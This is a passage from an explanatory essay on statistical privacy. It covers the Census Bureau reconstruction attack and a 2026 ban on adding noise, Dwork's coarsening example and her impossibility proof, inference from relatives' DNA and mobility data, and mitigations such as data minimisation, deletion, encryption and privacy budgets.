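Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables. That can't be true of the 70% of blocks with only one solution. Abowd and colleagues calculated that, for the country as a whole, any other solution could differ in at most 20.1% of records.

A stronger objection is that nobody has shown how much harm resulted, even though Abowd and colleagues have shown convincingly that the old protection was broken. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, says there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal a named person's answers. Somebody who did this in secret wouldn't document it, but they would also need to know a good deal about people already, just to learn their race. *Anonymization*, a review of the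 field, reports no other known successful attack of this type on real published statistics. Abowd and colleagues answer that the same method could reveal more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage or an adopted child.

The U.S. Census Bureau switched to differential privacy for the 2020 Census. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Bureau from adding noise to any new statistics. Under the order, the preferred method is "coarsening", which means giving less detail, and the Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and aims to address concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

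Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, calls the order political and argues that coarsening can fail. In her example, a county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company, and the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two businesses at a time. The totals are 17 employees for the northern town's two businesses, 13 for the two bottlers, and 20 for the only two publicly owned firms, the northern brewery and the southern bottler. Adding the first and third totals and subtracting the second leaves twice the northern brewery's count, so the brewery has (17 + 20 − 13) / 2 = 12 employees.

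The Bureau can prevent this by publishing less. At an August 2026 conference, its officials conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that they also said they weren't discontinuing any products. Both can be true if the products continue with less detail. Abowd and colleagues studied the alternatives for the 2020 Census and concluded that withholding figures or swapping more households would either fail to protect people or spoil the data for drawing voting districts. Many of them had worked at the Bureau, so they were partly judging their own agency's system. The Bureau plans to release sample data for the 2030 Census in mid-2027, which will let outsiders see how much detail remains.

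### Why complete secrecy is impossible

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful database can meet this goal.

Her example was about height. Suppose Maria's colleagues know that she is 5 centimetres taller than the average woman in her country, but don't know the average. If a health agency then publishes the average as 165 centimetres, they learn that Maria is 170 centimetres tall, whether or not the agency ever measured her.

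The proof extends this to any secret. A useful statistic contains information people couldn't have predicted, so it can act as a key. Suppose Maria's PIN is 7301 and the last four digits of a forthcoming statistic will be 4822. Someone has a note with the last four digits of their sum, 2123. The note is useless until the agency publishes the statistic, when its holder can recover the PIN by subtraction. Nobody is likely to hold such a note, but the proof shows that a publisher can't promise complete secrecy without knowing everything its readers know.

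Abowd and colleagues describe an imaginary Jane Doe in Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents are white. Anyone can infer with 96.7% confidence that Jane is white, even if she never answered the census. Differential privacy permits this inference, just as it permits inferring a disease from a rash. It guarantees only that Jane's own answers will add very little to what others can infer about her.

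### What other people's data reveals

Data shared by friends, relatives or neighbours can expose a person. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* measured how well other people's movements predict a person's own. Acquaintances' data contained up to 94% of the useful information. Strangers who visited the same places at about the same times together supplied up to 85%. Finding those strangers requires some knowledge of where the person goes, so an attacker without it would do worse.

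DNA is a starker example because relatives share it. In 2018, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that a genetic database of 1.3 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative of about 60% of Americans of European descent. Investigators can get from such a match to a name using family trees and a rough age and location. Each new customer therefore reduces the privacy of hundreds of relatives who never sent in a sample. Those relatives can't prevent this by refusing to take part, and the customer's consent doesn't protect them.

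### What remains possible

Collecting less data is the surest way to protect privacy. If a shop stores only a customer's year of birth instead of the full date, its record holds about 8.5 fewer bits of information, and nobody can steal or subpoena the day and month from it. Companies can also leave raw data on people's own devices, as in federated learning, though the model updates that the devices send still need protection.

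Deleting personal data limits how much of it accumulates. A search engine that erases its logs after three months has far less to leak than one that keeps them for ten years. But a company can delete only its own copies. Netflix couldn't recall the ratings that people had already downloaded, and deleting a record doesn't remove it from a model that has memorized it.

Encryption can keep a message secret from the company that carries it if only the sender and recipient have the keys. The company may still see who is writing to whom and when, and the recipient can pass the message on. Encryption does not protect the contents of a forum post that its author wants strangers to read.

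Limits on combining data are useful because identifying details add up only when someone can combine them. Companies can give a customer a different identifier in each database, and laws can forbid them to use data for a new purpose. Hospitals can let researchers study records inside a secure system instead of sending out copies. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* argues that such a system can stop researchers from bringing in a second dataset that contains names. For public posts, Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads. This would slow an attacker, but language models can link two accounts by what their owners write, so removing shared identifiers no longer prevents the accounts from being linked.

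A privacy budget is the only one of these measures that sets a mathematical limit on the total leak from published statistics. An organization sets a maximum epsilon for everything it will ever publish from a dataset, and stops publishing when it reaches that maximum. This suits a census, where one agency controls every release, but nobody controls every release about a person on the internet. If fifty companies publish statistics about the same customers, their epsilons add up, and no company's budget covers what those customers post about themselves.
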